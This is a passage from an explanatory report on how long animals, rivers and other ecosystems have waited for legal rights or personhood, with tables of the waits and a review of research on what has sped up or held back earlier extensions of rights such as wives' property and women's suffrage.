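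The majority in Happy's case relied less on duties. Writing for the majority in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) claimed only that personhood is "often connected" with the ability to bear duties. The Michigan appeal court revived the argument in 2025 using social contract theory, under which people gain legal protection by giving up some natural liberty and agreeing to obey the law. Chimpanzees cannot make that exchange. Welch replied that young children and some disabled adults can't make it either, and that Thomas Hobbes, one of the philosophers the court had relied on, had recognised this problem.

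### Is habeas corpus only for humans?

DiFiore's main argument is that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", however intelligent other animals may be. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, called this circular, since the case was about whether the law should limit this protection to humans.

The dissenters also relied on past cases in which judges had granted habeas corpus to people whom the law barely recognised, including enslaved people and wives confined by their husbands. In one case, a New York judge freed eight enslaved people whom a slaveholder had brought into the state while travelling from Virginia to Texas. New York's highest court upheld the decision in 1860, three years after Dred Scott lost in the US Supreme Court. Wilson noted that such rulings freed only the people in front of the judge, but sometimes started a public debate that led to wider reform.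 DiFiore called the comparison with elephants "odious". Wilson and Rivera said they were not equating anyone with an elephant, only showing that judges had used the procedure for people whom the law treated as property. Their examples show that judges could grant habeas corpus to someone who was legally property, but everyone in those cases was human, so they can't settle whether species matters.

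Several courts have also objected that the elephants' lawyers want to move them to a sanctuary, which is another kind of captivity, while habeas corpus normally leads to release. Wilson answered that judges have long used habeas corpus to move children from one guardian to another.

### Where would it stop?

DiFiore predicted an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" if Happy won, affecting farming, medical research and pet ownership. Wilson proposed that judges weigh the harm of captivity to the animal against its value to the owner and society. DiFiore answered that habeas corpus tests whether a detention is legal, not whether a judge thinks the prisoner would be better off elsewhere. She also asked about pigs and chickens, which farmers keep in far tighter conditions than Happy's.

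The hardest question for the dissenters is which species qualify, and they gave no clear rule. Zoos could manage without elephants, but judges know that the next petition could be about chickens, and a principle that also covered them would threaten a large industry.

### Should legislatures decide?

Almost every American court has told the campaigners to take their case to lawmakers. The Colorado justices reasoned that including animals in the word "person" would be so large a step that legislators would have made it explicit. Rivera argued, by contrast, that judges created habeas corpus and are responsible for its limits, and DiFiore conceded that New York's courts define its scope. Courts in states with detailed statutes have more reason to defer to lawmakers. In the appeal *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, Hiraoka (2026) held that Hawaii's habeas corpus statute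 had replaced the older judge-made version. According to the Hawaiʻi State Judiciary's *Oral Arguments Schedule*, the questions now before the state's Supreme Court are whether that is right and whether the judge-made version covers animals.

No American legislature has accepted the invitation to grant personhood, and some have banned it for animals and AI together.

The judges have mostly not disputed the science. The trial judge in Happy's case found her to be an intelligent, autonomous being and "more than just a legal thing", then dismissed the petition because of earlier rulings. So further research on elephant minds probably won't win these cases, whereas a review of crab minds helped to change a British bill within months. The most likely explanation is that recognising crabs as sentient only required ministers to read some reports, while recognising an elephant as a person would require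 a court to take it away from a zoo.

### Wins, losses and gaps

Courts in Argentina have ruled twice in favour of an animal's rights, and courts in Ecuador and Pakistan once each. Colombia's courts made one such ruling and then reversed it, India's have ruled both ways, and Austria's refused to recognise an animal's rights. In the United States, appeal courts in seven states have rejected personhood for animals: New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Colorado, Michigan, Hawaii and Pennsylvania. The true number of losses worldwide is surely higher, because newspapers are more likely to report wins than losses.

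The seven American losses are much weaker evidence than seven independent losses would be, because one organisation brought most of the cases with similar arguments and the judges cite each other. Colorado's justices quoted the New York ruling at length, and Hiraoka then cited the Colorado and Michigan rulings. Other courts could cite a win in Hawaii in the same way.

| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
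|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 1789 or 1796 | Maine, 1821 | First | 32 or 25 |
| Protection from cruelty | 1789 or 1796 | Britain, 1822 | Settled | 33 or 26 |
| Recognition as sentient | 1991 | EU treaty, 1997 | First | 6 |
| Recognition as sentient | 1991 | EU treaty, 2009 | Settled | 18 |
| Recognition of crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient | 2005 or 2016 | Britain, 2022 | Settled | 17 or 6 |
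| Legal personhood | 1993 | Argentina, 2015 or 2016 | First | 22 or 23 |
| Legal rights for wild animals | 2019 | Ecuador, 2022 | Settled | 3 |
| Legal personhood | 2017 | Colombia, none by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 9 |
| Legal personhood | 1993 or 2013 | United States, none by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 33 or 13 |

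## How long did rivers and other parts of nature wait?

In 1972 a law professor in Los Angeles proposed that rivers and forests should have legal rights, and within months a justice of the US Supreme Court agreed. Almost nothing happened for three decades. A small town in Pennsylvania passed the first law recognising such rights in 2006, and Ecuador put nature's rights into its constitution two years later. Many of the laws and rulings since then cover a single river, lagoon or mountain, and higher authorities have cancelled several of them.

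### Stone's guardian

Christopher Stone was trying to wake up a sleepy property class when he first asked whether trees should be able to sue, according to Morris's *Does Nature Have Rights?*. He made the idea a serious proposal in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which begins with the observation that every extension of rights seemed unthinkable beforehand. Stone thought the problem was circular, because people resist giving a thing rights until they value it for itself, and find it hard to value it for itself until it has rights.

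An entity holds rights in Stone's sense only if some public body will review actions that conflict with them. The entity must also be able to sue, the court must consider harm to the entity itself, and any remedy must benefit it. A polluted stream met none of these conditions. Only people who owned land along it could sue, and the court weighed their losses against the polluter's costs.

Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, but only $3,000 to the landowners downstream. If stopping the pollution costs more than $3,000, the factory can pay the landowners and keep polluting, and none of the money goes towards cleaning the water. If a hundred landowners lose $100 each, perhaps none will bother to sue.

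Stone proposed copying the law for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. A group such as the Environmental Defense Fund would ask a court to appoint it as the stream's guardian. It could then inspect the water, speak at official hearings and sue in the stream's name, with damages based on the cost of restoration. If it lost, the result would bind the stream, so another group could not bring the same case. A court could replace a guardian with a conflict of interest.

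One objection to giving rivers rights is that nobody knows what a river wants. Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the attorney general could tell what the United States needed. His reply works when the need is clear, as with a dry lawn or a river full of mine waste. It helps less when a guardian has to choose between two kinds of fish that need different water levels. The Oregon judges who worried about a guardian guessing at a horse's wishes would presumably worry more about a river's.

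Stone wasn't the first to raise the question. He cites a 1971 article called "Has Nature Any Right to Life?" in a footnote, but counting from that article would add only a year to the gaps. In another footnote, he suggests that readers could apply his analysis to animals, "humanoids" and computers.

### A dissent, then silence

While Stone was writing, the US Supreme Court was considering a case that suited his argument. Walt Disney's company planned a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club, a conservation group, had sued to stop officials from approving it. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the majority ruled that the club lacked standing because it had not claimed that any of its members used the valley.

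Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent. He would have let the valley sue in its own name, as ships and companies already could. His version of guardianship was looser than Stone's because a court would not need to appoint a guardian. People with a "meaningful relation" to the place, such as canoeists, zoologists or loggers, would speak for it.

The majority opinion may have delayed legal rights for nature by making them less necessary. It accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife could count as an injury, so a conservation group needed only a member who hiked in the threatened place. The Sierra Club amended its complaint to do this, and Disney never built the resort. Once groups could sue this way, they had little reason to argue that a valley was a legal person. England's partial reform of 1857 had weakened the case for wives' property rights in a similar way.

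Hardly anyone asked lawmakers to recognise nature's rights in the years after 1972. *Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions* counts only four initiatives worldwide by 2004, then 28 by 2008 and 353 by 2023. For most of the wait, therefore, there was no campaign, much like the long period when slavery's opponents were scattered writers and Quaker meetings.

### A coal town and a constitution

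Tamaqua, a Pennsylvania borough of about 7,000 people, recognised the rights of ecosystems in a law about sewage. Companies had been dumping sludge from other states in the area's abandoned mine pits, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Tamaqua Borough (USA) Ordinance*, an entry in a database run by an international group of researchers. Residents were frightened because two boys elsewhere in Pennsylvania had died of infections in the 1990s after exposure to sludge. State and federal rules prevented the borough from banning the dumping outright.

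A local group, the Army for a Clean Environment, worked with the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), a non-profit law group, on a more radical ordinance, which Tamaqua Borough (2006) adopted on 19 September. It banned companies from spreading sludge and declared that companies in that business were not "persons" within the borough. It gave that status instead to "natural communities, and ecosystems", so that their civil rights could be enforced. Any resident could sue over damage to an ecosystem without having suffered a loss, and the borough had to spend the damages on restoration. The ordinance meets all of Stone's conditions, although it makes every resident a potential guardian.

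Whole Community News' *CELDF releases 1st 'State of Rights of Nature Report'* (2026) counts the 34 years from Stone's article to Tamaqua as the time it took for a thought experiment to become law. But first recognition requires a state, province or country, and Tamaqua is a borough. The distinction matters because a state can easily overrule a local council. East Brunswick, a township also in Pennsylvania, passed a similar ordinance the same year, but a state court invalidated it for conflicting with state law, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

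The first legal recognition of nature's rights came in Ecuador in 2008, 36 years after Stone's article. Ecuador was replacing its whole constitution, so supporters of nature's rights had only to persuade the assembly drafting it. Voters then approved the document in a referendum, with no separate vote on nature. The idea also had local roots. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Rights of Nature* points to *buen vivir* ("living well"), an Andean philosophy of harmony between people and the natural world.

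Ecuador's constitution lets any person or community ask the authorities to enforce nature's rights. Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people (Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights, *Rights of Nature Law Library*). This corrects the flaw Stone described in the stream example. The assembly started work in November 2007, so the wait within Ecuador was about a year. In November 2025, more than 60% of voters chose to keep the constitution (Center for Democratic and Environmental Rights, *Ecuador Constitutional Court*, 2026).

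### New Zealand's forest, river and mountain

New Zealand's laws came out of negotiations over land and water that the Crown had taken from Māori. The Tūhoe people wanted Te Urewera back, a forested region that had been a national park since 1954. The prime minister ruled that out in 2010. In 2014 Parliament passed a compromise that made Te Urewera a legal person that owns itself. A board can make contracts and go to court on its behalf, but cannot sell the land. Tūhoe and the government initially appointed equal numbers of board members, but Tūhoe now choose six of the nine.

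The Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017. Two people speak for it under the title Te Pou Tupua, one nominated by the tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, but not its water, and the law did not change existing private property rights. The settlement also included a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health.

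In January 2025 Parliament gave the same kind of status to Taranaki Maunga, the volcano British settlers called Mount Egmont, and to its neighbouring peaks. The government had agreed to this in principle in December 2017, so the wait was at least seven years. The tribes of the region choose four of the eight people who represent the mountain, and the conservation minister appoints the others.

The length of the Whanganui River's wait depends on the start date. Wockner (2026), in *‘Rights of Nature’ and Colorado’s Climate Solutions*, calls the 2017 law the result of a 140-year legal battle. Whanganui Māori began petitioning Parliament about the river in the 1870s, and counting from 1873 gives a gap of 144 years. They later fought over ownership of the riverbed in the courts from 1938 to 1962. The gap is only eight or nine years if counted from about 2008 or 2009, when the talks that produced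 the settlement resumed after an earlier round had stalled.

Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The petitioners of the 1870s wanted authority over their river, and they did not ask Parliament to make it a legal person. That idea became a way to settle the dispute only in the later talks. The shorter gap fits the rule better, because the rule counts from a demand for the specific status. Still, it would be misleading to say that Whanganui Māori waited only nine years for what they wanted.

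### Colombia and Spain

Colombian judges recognised the Atrato River as a rights-holder on their own initiative. Nobody had sued for that status, so there is no wait to measure. Communities along the river, most of them Afro-Colombian or indigenous, sued in 2015 because illegal mining was poisoning the water. They asked the courts to protect their own rights, such as those to health and food. The Constitutional Court did so in 2016, and also gave the river rights of its own, with guardians from both the government and the communities.

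*Constitutional Law, Ecosystems, and Indigenous Peoples in Colombia* records that Colombian courts have since recognised many other ecosystems as rights-holders, including the Amazon and the Magdalena River. But each ruling covers a particular place. International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill* (2026) describes a 20-article bill, introduced this summer, that would turn the rulings on rivers into a national system.

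Fertiliser from farms had damaged the Mar Menor, a large saltwater lagoon in south-east Spain, and thousands of dead fish washed ashore in 2019. In 2020 Teresa Vicente, a professor of legal philosophy, and other campaigners launched a citizens' bill to make the lagoon a legal person. About 640,000 people signed it, more than the 500,000 needed to put it before parliament, which passed it in 2022. The far-right party Vox challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024.

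Anyone can go to court on behalf of the Mar Menor lagoon. On 20 May 2026 the lagoon appeared before a court in Cartagena as both a victim and a private prosecutor in a criminal case about pollution from industrial farming, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Initiative Index*.

### Reversals

In March 2017, days after New Zealand's river law passed, the high court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and made several officials their guardians. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Codebook* (2026) classes the Ganges ruling as one in which only the judges raised the idea. The state government appealed, asking whether the families of people who drowned in floods could sue the officials for damages, and how one state could be responsible for rivers that flow through several. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

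The objection about floods is strong, because a legal person can be sued as well as sue. New Zealand's Parliament could settle such questions in a long statute, but the Uttarakhand judges had left them open. The suspension did not stop other Indian judges from doing the same. In July 2026 the Madras High Court recognised the Thamirabarani River as a person on the grounds that "She is a deity". Indian law had long treated temples and Hindu deities as legal persons, so this was a smaller step than it would be elsewhere.

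Voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019. Toxic algae, which feed on farm fertiliser, had cut off the city's drinking water for several days in 2014. A farm sued the day after the vote, and a federal judge struck down the whole law on 27 February 2020, according to The Observatory's *How the Rights of Nature Movement Is Reshaping Law and Culture*. The judge found the lake's right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" too vague to enforce. Farmers had pointed out that some fertiliser might reach the lake even if they followed the best available practices, so they could never be sure they were obeying the law. The judge also held that Toledo had exceeded its powers as a city.

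In July 2019, before the ruling, Ohio's legislators barred ecosystems, and anyone acting for them, from suing in the state's trial courts. In 2020 Florida banned local governments from granting rights to nature. A few months later, voters in Orange County, Florida, approved rights for their rivers and lakes, but a judge ruled that the state ban overrode those rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed wider bans that also cover AI.

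### How many measures are there?

The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor lists 599 initiatives in 56 countries. Its codebook defines an initiative as any process aimed at adopting or implementing a legal provision that goes beyond human interests. The total includes drafts and failures, so it is not a count of laws in force. It also covers animal rights and laws against ecocide (severe environmental damage that is widespread or long-term). Entries include a Norwegian company's decision to give nature a seat on its board, which is listed as approved, and a failed petition to credit an Ecuadorian forest as co-author of a song.

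Fewer of the entries explicitly give rights to some part of nature. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rights Of Nature* list runs to 67 pages with about eight entries each, which suggests roughly 530 entries, again including failures. Earth Law Center's *Pacha Mama vs the State* refers to more than 600 initiatives that use rights of nature, which seems to confuse this narrower group with the total. About 40 rivers, lakes and similar bodies of water had won legal rights as of 2025, according to Reissland Lichman (2026), of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI).

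*Global Patterns and Trends* reports that authorities approved 229 of the 297 initiatives they had decided, or 77%. That figure is far too optimistic as an estimate of the chance that a legislature would accept a new claim, because many of the approved measures are non-binding declarations. The Monitor's current rules also treat repeated attempts to pass much the same measure as a single initiative, so a group that loses two local votes and wins the third can count as one success and no failures.

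### Did the laws change anything?

Little research has examined whether these laws have helped the environment. IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights In Ecuador* reports on a study of 14 well-known cases, few of which had ecological data from both before and after recognition.

The most detailed recent evidence is discouraging. SEI's *Rights of rivers in practice* (2026) examined Colombia's Atrato River and a 2019 decision that made every river in Bangladesh a legal person. In Bangladesh, officials mostly evicted people who had built on riverbanks, and the ruling did not match the legal powers of the agencies responsible for rivers. In Colombia, planners did not include the court's orders in their river plans, and restoration could not keep up with new damage. Inside Climate News' *Rights of Nature Laws Are Coming Up Against Legal Systems* reports that the rivers remain polluted. It's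 impossible to say whether they would be worse without legal rights, because there is no comparison with similar rivers that lack them.

The result was better in Ecuador, where the Constitutional Court revoked permits for mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest rich in rare species, in 2021. The court relied partly on nature's rights and partly on local people's rights to water and to be consulted. The ruling came 13 years after the constitution recognised nature's rights. Dr Kahui, who led the study of 14 cases, told IFLScience that not much happened in Ecuador at first, and that judges applied the new rights more often over time. As with Wyoming's LLC law, legal recognition can come long before anyone can rely on it.

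### The gaps side by side

The table marks laws for a single river, forest, mountain or lagoon as "one place only". These laws came after Ecuador's constitution, so they were not the first to recognise rights for nature, and they do not give nature rights throughout a country. Tamaqua is included only for comparison.

| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
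| Rights of nature (comparison only) | 1972 | Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, 2006 | Local only | 34 |
| Rights of nature | 1972 | Ecuador, 2008 | First | 36 |
| Rights of nature | 2007 | Ecuador, 2008 | Settled | About 1 |
| Personhood for Te Urewera | 2010 at the latest | New Zealand, 2014 | One place only | At least 4 |
| Personhood for the Whanganui River | 1873 or about 2008 | New Zealand, 2017 | One place only | 144 or about 9 |
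| Personhood for Taranaki Maunga | December 2017 at the latest | New Zealand, January 2025 | One place only | At least 7 |
| Personhood for the Mar Menor | 2020 | Spain, 2022 | One place only | 2 |
| Personhood for the Ganges and Yamuna | 2017 | India, none in force by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 9 |
| Rights of nature | 1972 | United States, no state known to have granted them by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 54 |

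## What has sped recognition up, and what has held it back?

Nature's rights took 36 years to reach a national constitution, while the limited liability company took two to become law in a state. The reasons for the difference are hard to test. Researchers have tested explanations statistically for wives' property rights and the right to vote, but for companies, animals and rivers the evidence is little more than comparisons of a few campaigns.

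### Why husbands gave up power

Almost all the American legislators who gave wives property rights answered only to male voters, so economists have looked for something that men gained.

Geddes and Lueck argue that under coverture a wife had little reason to learn a trade or run a shop well, because she had no claim to what she earned. As cities grew and skilled work paid better, her family lost more income as a result, and her husband could be better off if she owned her earnings. They tested the idea on 48 states at each census from 1850 to 1920, with 357 usable observations. A state with average urbanisation, wealth and schooling for girls had about a 75% chance of having both a property law and an earnings law. The chance was 12 to 20% if all three were one standard deviation below average, and close to 100% if all three were one standard deviation above.

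However, under 5% of married American women were in the labour force at the end of the century, according to Doepke and Tertilt's *Women's Liberation* (2009). They think men supported women's rights out of concern for their children. In their model, a man wants no rights for his own wife, but he wants his daughters to have some power over their husbands. He also wants his children to marry well-educated people, and assumes that mothers with more say at home will insist on more schooling. Once education pays well enough, these concerns outweigh the loss of control over his wife.

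Their evidence is mainly about timing. American women had almost seven children each at the start of the nineteenth century and about 3.5 at the end, while the share of children in primary school rose from less than half to nearly all. Politicians' arguments also shifted from the rights of husbands to the needs of children. But many other things changed over that century, so the fact that these trends moved together doesn't show much about cause. Fernández (2011) adds in *Women's Rights and Development* that men who wanted educated children could have made school compulsory, which they also did.

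Fernández's own explanation assumes only that fathers care about their daughters. Whatever a man left to his daughter came under his son-in-law's control, so coverture worked like a tax on her inheritance. In smaller families each child inherited more, so each daughter lost more to coverture and fathers had more reason to support reform. Across 356 observations of states and territories, a decrease of 0.12 older children per woman was associated with a chance of reform about 12 percentage points higher. Once Fernández included family size, wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect, so part of Geddes and Lueck's result may be explained by smaller families.

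Wealth alone does not easily explain why four states still lacked one or both laws in 1920, since they were richer on average than the states that had passed both by 1880. Three of the four had community property, a system inherited from France or Spain in which a wife owned half of what the couple acquired but her husband controlled it. Fernández found that such states were 19 to 64 percentage points less likely to have reformed, depending on the model. Wives' existing rights presumably made reform less urgent there, much as England's partial reform of 1857 did. But partial rights don't always cause delay. Geddes and Lueck expected the same effect in states whose special courts enforced marriage settlements, but in one model those states were more likely to reform.

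### When existing rights-holders stand to lose

Husbands also lost property when wives gained it, but most of them had daughters or sisters who might benefit. Slave owners had no comparable gain to offset their loss. Britain overcame their resistance by paying them £20 million in compensation, while the United States did so only through a civil war. Similar evidence comes from Prussia, where a bill to democratise the vote failed shortly before the First World War. Concentrated landownership made reform less likely there, even after allowing for income inequality.

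Recognition came sooner where existing rights-holders had less to lose. Ten of the twelve American states that let women vote by 1914 were in the West, where men usually outnumbered women by a wide margin and so risked less by sharing the vote. Geddes and Lueck's main estimates show no such effect for women's property laws, as one would expect if men were worried about the number of women voters.

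How much others stood to lose may also explain most of the apparent advantage of practical claims over moral ones. LLCs, DAOs and wives' property rights in Mississippi, which were mostly practical claims, won first recognition in two to five years. Abolition, women's suffrage, animal personhood and rights of nature took between 21 and 89 years. But European governments called animals sentient six years after a petition that made a purely moral claim, because the words committed them to little. And the LLC, despite being a practical claim, was of little use for eleven years while the tax authorities stood to lose revenue. In this small set of cases, how much others stood to lose is a better guide to the wait than the type of argument.

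### Parties looking for voters

Politicians sometimes extend the vote because they expect the new voters to support them. Teele (2020) argues in *Women & the Vote* that this explains why women gained the vote in many of the countries where some men could vote before them, which make up about 44% of the total. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage, and the rest mostly enfranchised everyone at once or did so after a change of regime. Teele thinks reform in the first group needed a party that feared losing and a women's movement large enough to show that party how women might vote.

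This would explain some sudden changes of mind. Legislators in Québec repeatedly refused women the vote until the Liberal Party, facing an election in 1939, hoped to win with women's support. It would also explain why, in the 32 countries for which Teele compared leaders, conservatives were as likely as the left to be in power when women won the vote. In Chile, conservatives expected Catholic women to vote for them. Where conservatives were less confident of women's support, they bargained for limits, and the first British and Norwegian laws gave the vote only to older or wealthier women.

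Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data from the first representative institutions to the present and also concluded that parties treated women's suffrage as a tool of electoral competition. The analysis excludes the United States because its states set their own rules. Teele's chapter on the United States, *Remember the Ladies*, attributes success there to a broad coalition of women combined with closely contested state legislatures.

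Latin America is the main counter-example. Castillo argues in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* that before the Second World War, politicians there would give women the vote only if they expected to gain votes and believed women voters would not upset the social order. In most countries these two considerations conflicted, and politicians blocked reform.

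Rivers and chimpanzees cannot vote, so parties can compete only for the votes of their human supporters. Those supporters can still matter. Spanish politicians who considered the Mar Menor bill knew that about 640,000 people had signed it.

### Riots

Acemoglu and Robinson proposed in 2000 that elites share power to avoid revolution. A frightened government could offer cheaper bread instead, but the rioters would expect it to withdraw the offer once they went home. The vote is harder to take back, so they would be more likely to trust that concession to last.

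*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether unrest helped pass Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats to the new industrial cities and later helped abolitionists win a majority. The bill first passed the Commons by 302 votes to 301, and the government called an election to get a safer margin. In the months before, farm labourers had rioted across the English countryside. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of 244 constituencies, then checked whether reformers gained more seats since the 1830 election in places with more riots nearby. By their simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains.

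Rioters might have chosen places that were already turning towards reform. To account for this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, to help predict where riots took place, since the riots began near there and spread along the roads. They argue that travel time did not otherwise affect the vote. This method gave estimates two to five times as large.

Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and attributed the larger estimates to the assumption that riots had the same, steadily increasing effect everywhere. Saiegh concluded that the evidence does not show that riots got the bill passed, or that fear of revolution influenced the voters. Aidt and Franck themselves found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of the 302–301 vote, that peaceful agitation and political expedience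 also mattered. Even if the riots did speed up reform, the labourers who rioted gained nothing, because the Act gave the vote to men with more property.

The theory has broader support where class is concerned. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats led to reform in Europe and Africa as well. Przeworski finds that poorer men won the vote under threat of revolution, but women did not. In Haiti, enslaved people went further and took their freedom by force. Animals and rivers can't threaten anyone, and threats by their human supporters would not be equivalent.

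### Wars and new constitutions

One theory is that wars lead to wider rights because governments need willing soldiers and workers. Przeworski found no support for the part about soldiers, since the size of a country's army made no difference to whether it extended the vote. But extensions were much more likely in the years after a war.

Women's war work may have helped them win the vote sooner. Arnsbarger (2023) studies Michigan and New York, where voters rejected women's suffrage before the United States entered the First World War and approved it afterwards. This allows a comparison within each state, but campaigners had also had more time to persuade people by the later votes.

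Wars also destroy governments, and the people who replace them have to write new rules. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* links many of women's gains to the fall of empires after both world wars. A new constitution helps even without a war, because campaigners can add a clause to a document that voters want for other reasons. Ecuador's recognition of nature's rights and Vermont's ban on adult slavery both fit this pattern. Teele notes that since 1950 every new constitution that let men vote has also let women vote.

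France is a counter-example. It lost more than a million men in the First World War, yet French women could not vote until the end of the Second World War. Women in New Zealand won the vote in peacetime, under an existing constitution.

### Copying between jurisdictions

Geddes and Lueck found that the more of a state's neighbours had both laws on wives' property, the less likely the state was to have them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states copied their neighbours. Perhaps states were competing for settlers. One Californian delegate hoped that separate property would attract "women of fortune", but it would have attracted fewer of them once other states offered it too.

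Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. Over the century, conditions inside each country seem to have become less important and international influences more important. By the later decades, a government that denied women the vote was departing from what other governments treated as normal.

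A shared cause can look like copying. Thirty-four states passed LLC laws from 1990 to 1993, but all of them were responding to the same federal tax ruling. Judges, however, do copy openly. An Indian court recognised the Ganges days after New Zealand recognised the Whanganui, and American judges cite one another's refusals to free elephants. Copying can therefore spread a refusal as easily as a right, so whether it speeds up recognition depends on which decision is available to copy.

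### Settlements and official reviews

A forest, a river and a mountain in New Zealand became legal persons because neither side in a dispute over ownership would accept the other as owner. Making each place its own owner was a compromise. No statistical study has examined this kind of dispute as a trigger for recognition, and all three examples come from New Zealand's negotiations with Māori. New Zealand governments have signed dozens of other settlements without creating a legal person, so negotiation alone is not enough.

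An official review of evidence can give politicians a reason to act that doesn't look partisan. Britain protected crabs and octopuses five months after a review of their sentience. In July 1868 a House of Commons committee reported in favour of wives' property rights, according to Doepke and Tertilt, and wives gained ownership of their wages two years later. But the Privy Council published a long inquiry into the slave trade in 1789, and Parliament took another 18 years to ban it.

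Reviews probably work best when people disagree about facts and little money is at stake, which was true of crabs but not of zoo elephants. Governments may also commission reviews mainly when they are ready to act, in which case the review signals coming reform rather than causing it.

### Judges who refuse

Judges who reject a new kind of claimant often worry about who will come next. New York's highest court feared the effects on farms and laboratories if an elephant won, and officials in Uttarakhand feared lawsuits from the families of flood victims. These fears have hardly been tested. Ecuador's farms stayed open after its Constitutional Court recognised the rights of wild animals in 2022, but that ruling did not cover livestock in the way that American judges fear. A proper test would compare the number of lawsuits before and after recognition in several countries.

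American judges also tell campaigners to ask the legislature. Campaigners for animals must then appeal to politicians who answer only to human voters, many of whom eat meat or work in farming. Judges in Argentina did not wait for legislators, and judges in the United States acted before legislators on same-sex marriage.

A defeat in court is little help in predicting how much longer a group will wait. Constitutional amendments overrode *Dred Scott*'s denial of citizenship after 11 years and *Minor v. Happersett*, the ruling against women's suffrage, after 45. The Supreme Court overruled its one-sentence dismissal of a same-sex marriage case after 43 years. This range is too optimistic, because it includes only cases where the losing side eventually won.

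### Do early wins provoke bans?

Recognition can be reversed. *Bringing Politics Back In* records that three of the thirteen American states constitutionally barred people of colour from voting in 1790, and twenty of twenty-six did by 1840. Several states let immigrants vote before they became citizens, then repealed those laws by the 1920s. Black men gained the vote nationally in 1870, but southern Democrats had effectively nullified it by about 1900, according to *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America* (2018). Wyoming's women nearly lost the vote soon after winning it. The governor vetoed a repeal, and legislators fell one vote short of overriding the veto, according to NJCHS (2019), a historical society for the western federal courts.

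These reversals show that rights can be lost, but not that winning them too early caused the losses. The legal historian Michael Klarman makes that stronger claim in *From the Closet to the Altar* (2013), arguing that a court ruling ahead of public opinion can rouse opponents more than supporters. Massachusetts' highest court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2003, and the next year voters in thirteen other states wrote bans into their constitutions.

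Klarman's critics doubt that the rulings were to blame. Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel point out that opponents of abortion had organised well before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling, so the ruling can't have created the conflict. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin and colleagues, 2016) found no hostile shift in public opinion after gains for gay rights. Both sides could be partly right, because opponents who are already organised can pass a ban without changing anyone's mind.

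The lasting damage from a backlash may depend on whether campaigners can appeal to another authority. Even if the 2004 bans on same-sex marriage were a backlash, same-sex couples could marry in every state eleven years later. Ohio's ban on lawsuits by ecosystems, which came five months after Toledo's vote on Lake Erie, also looks like a reaction to an early win. It has lasted seven years, and no national court seems likely to strike it down.

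### A voice of one's own

Women petitioned, marched and lobbied, and enslaved people rebelled, sued and published accounts of their lives. There is some evidence that organising helped. Geddes and Lueck found that the longer a state had had a women's suffrage organisation, the more likely it was to have passed both property laws. Teele blames late suffrage in France and Switzerland partly on more cautious campaigners. But no reliable figures exist on the size of suffrage movements in different countries, so nobody can say how much a larger movement shortened the wait.

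Groups that make few or no demands can still gain legal recognition. Turkish women gained the vote without a mass movement, and horses gained protection from cruelty about as quickly as New Zealand's women gained the vote. But only a few courts and one or two constitutions have given those who cannot speak for themselves a right that seriously harms powerful people's interests. Those who cannot speak also depend on supporters, who can lose interest or disagree about what to ask for. After 1972, almost nobody campaigned for nature's rights for three decades.

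### Has legal change quickened?

In the United States, the time from the first state's law to a rule covering every state has become much shorter, at least among well-known reforms. The two marriage reforms are included for comparison, since they created no new rights-holder. The dates for wives' property come from Fernández, who covers 48 states and counts a state as reformed only when wives controlled both their property and their earnings.

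| Reform | First state | Every state | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Vermont, 1777 | 1865 | 88 |
| Interracial marriage | Pennsylvania, 1780, or California, 1948 | 1967 | 187 or 19 |
| Wives' property and earnings | Massachusetts, 1846 | 1980 | 134 |
| Women's vote | Wyoming Territory, 1869 | 1920 | 51 |
| Limited liability company | Wyoming, 1977 | 1996 | 19 |
| Same-sex marriage | Massachusetts, 2003 | 2015 | 12 |
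| Benefit corporation | Maryland, 2010 | Not by December 2026 | More than 16 |

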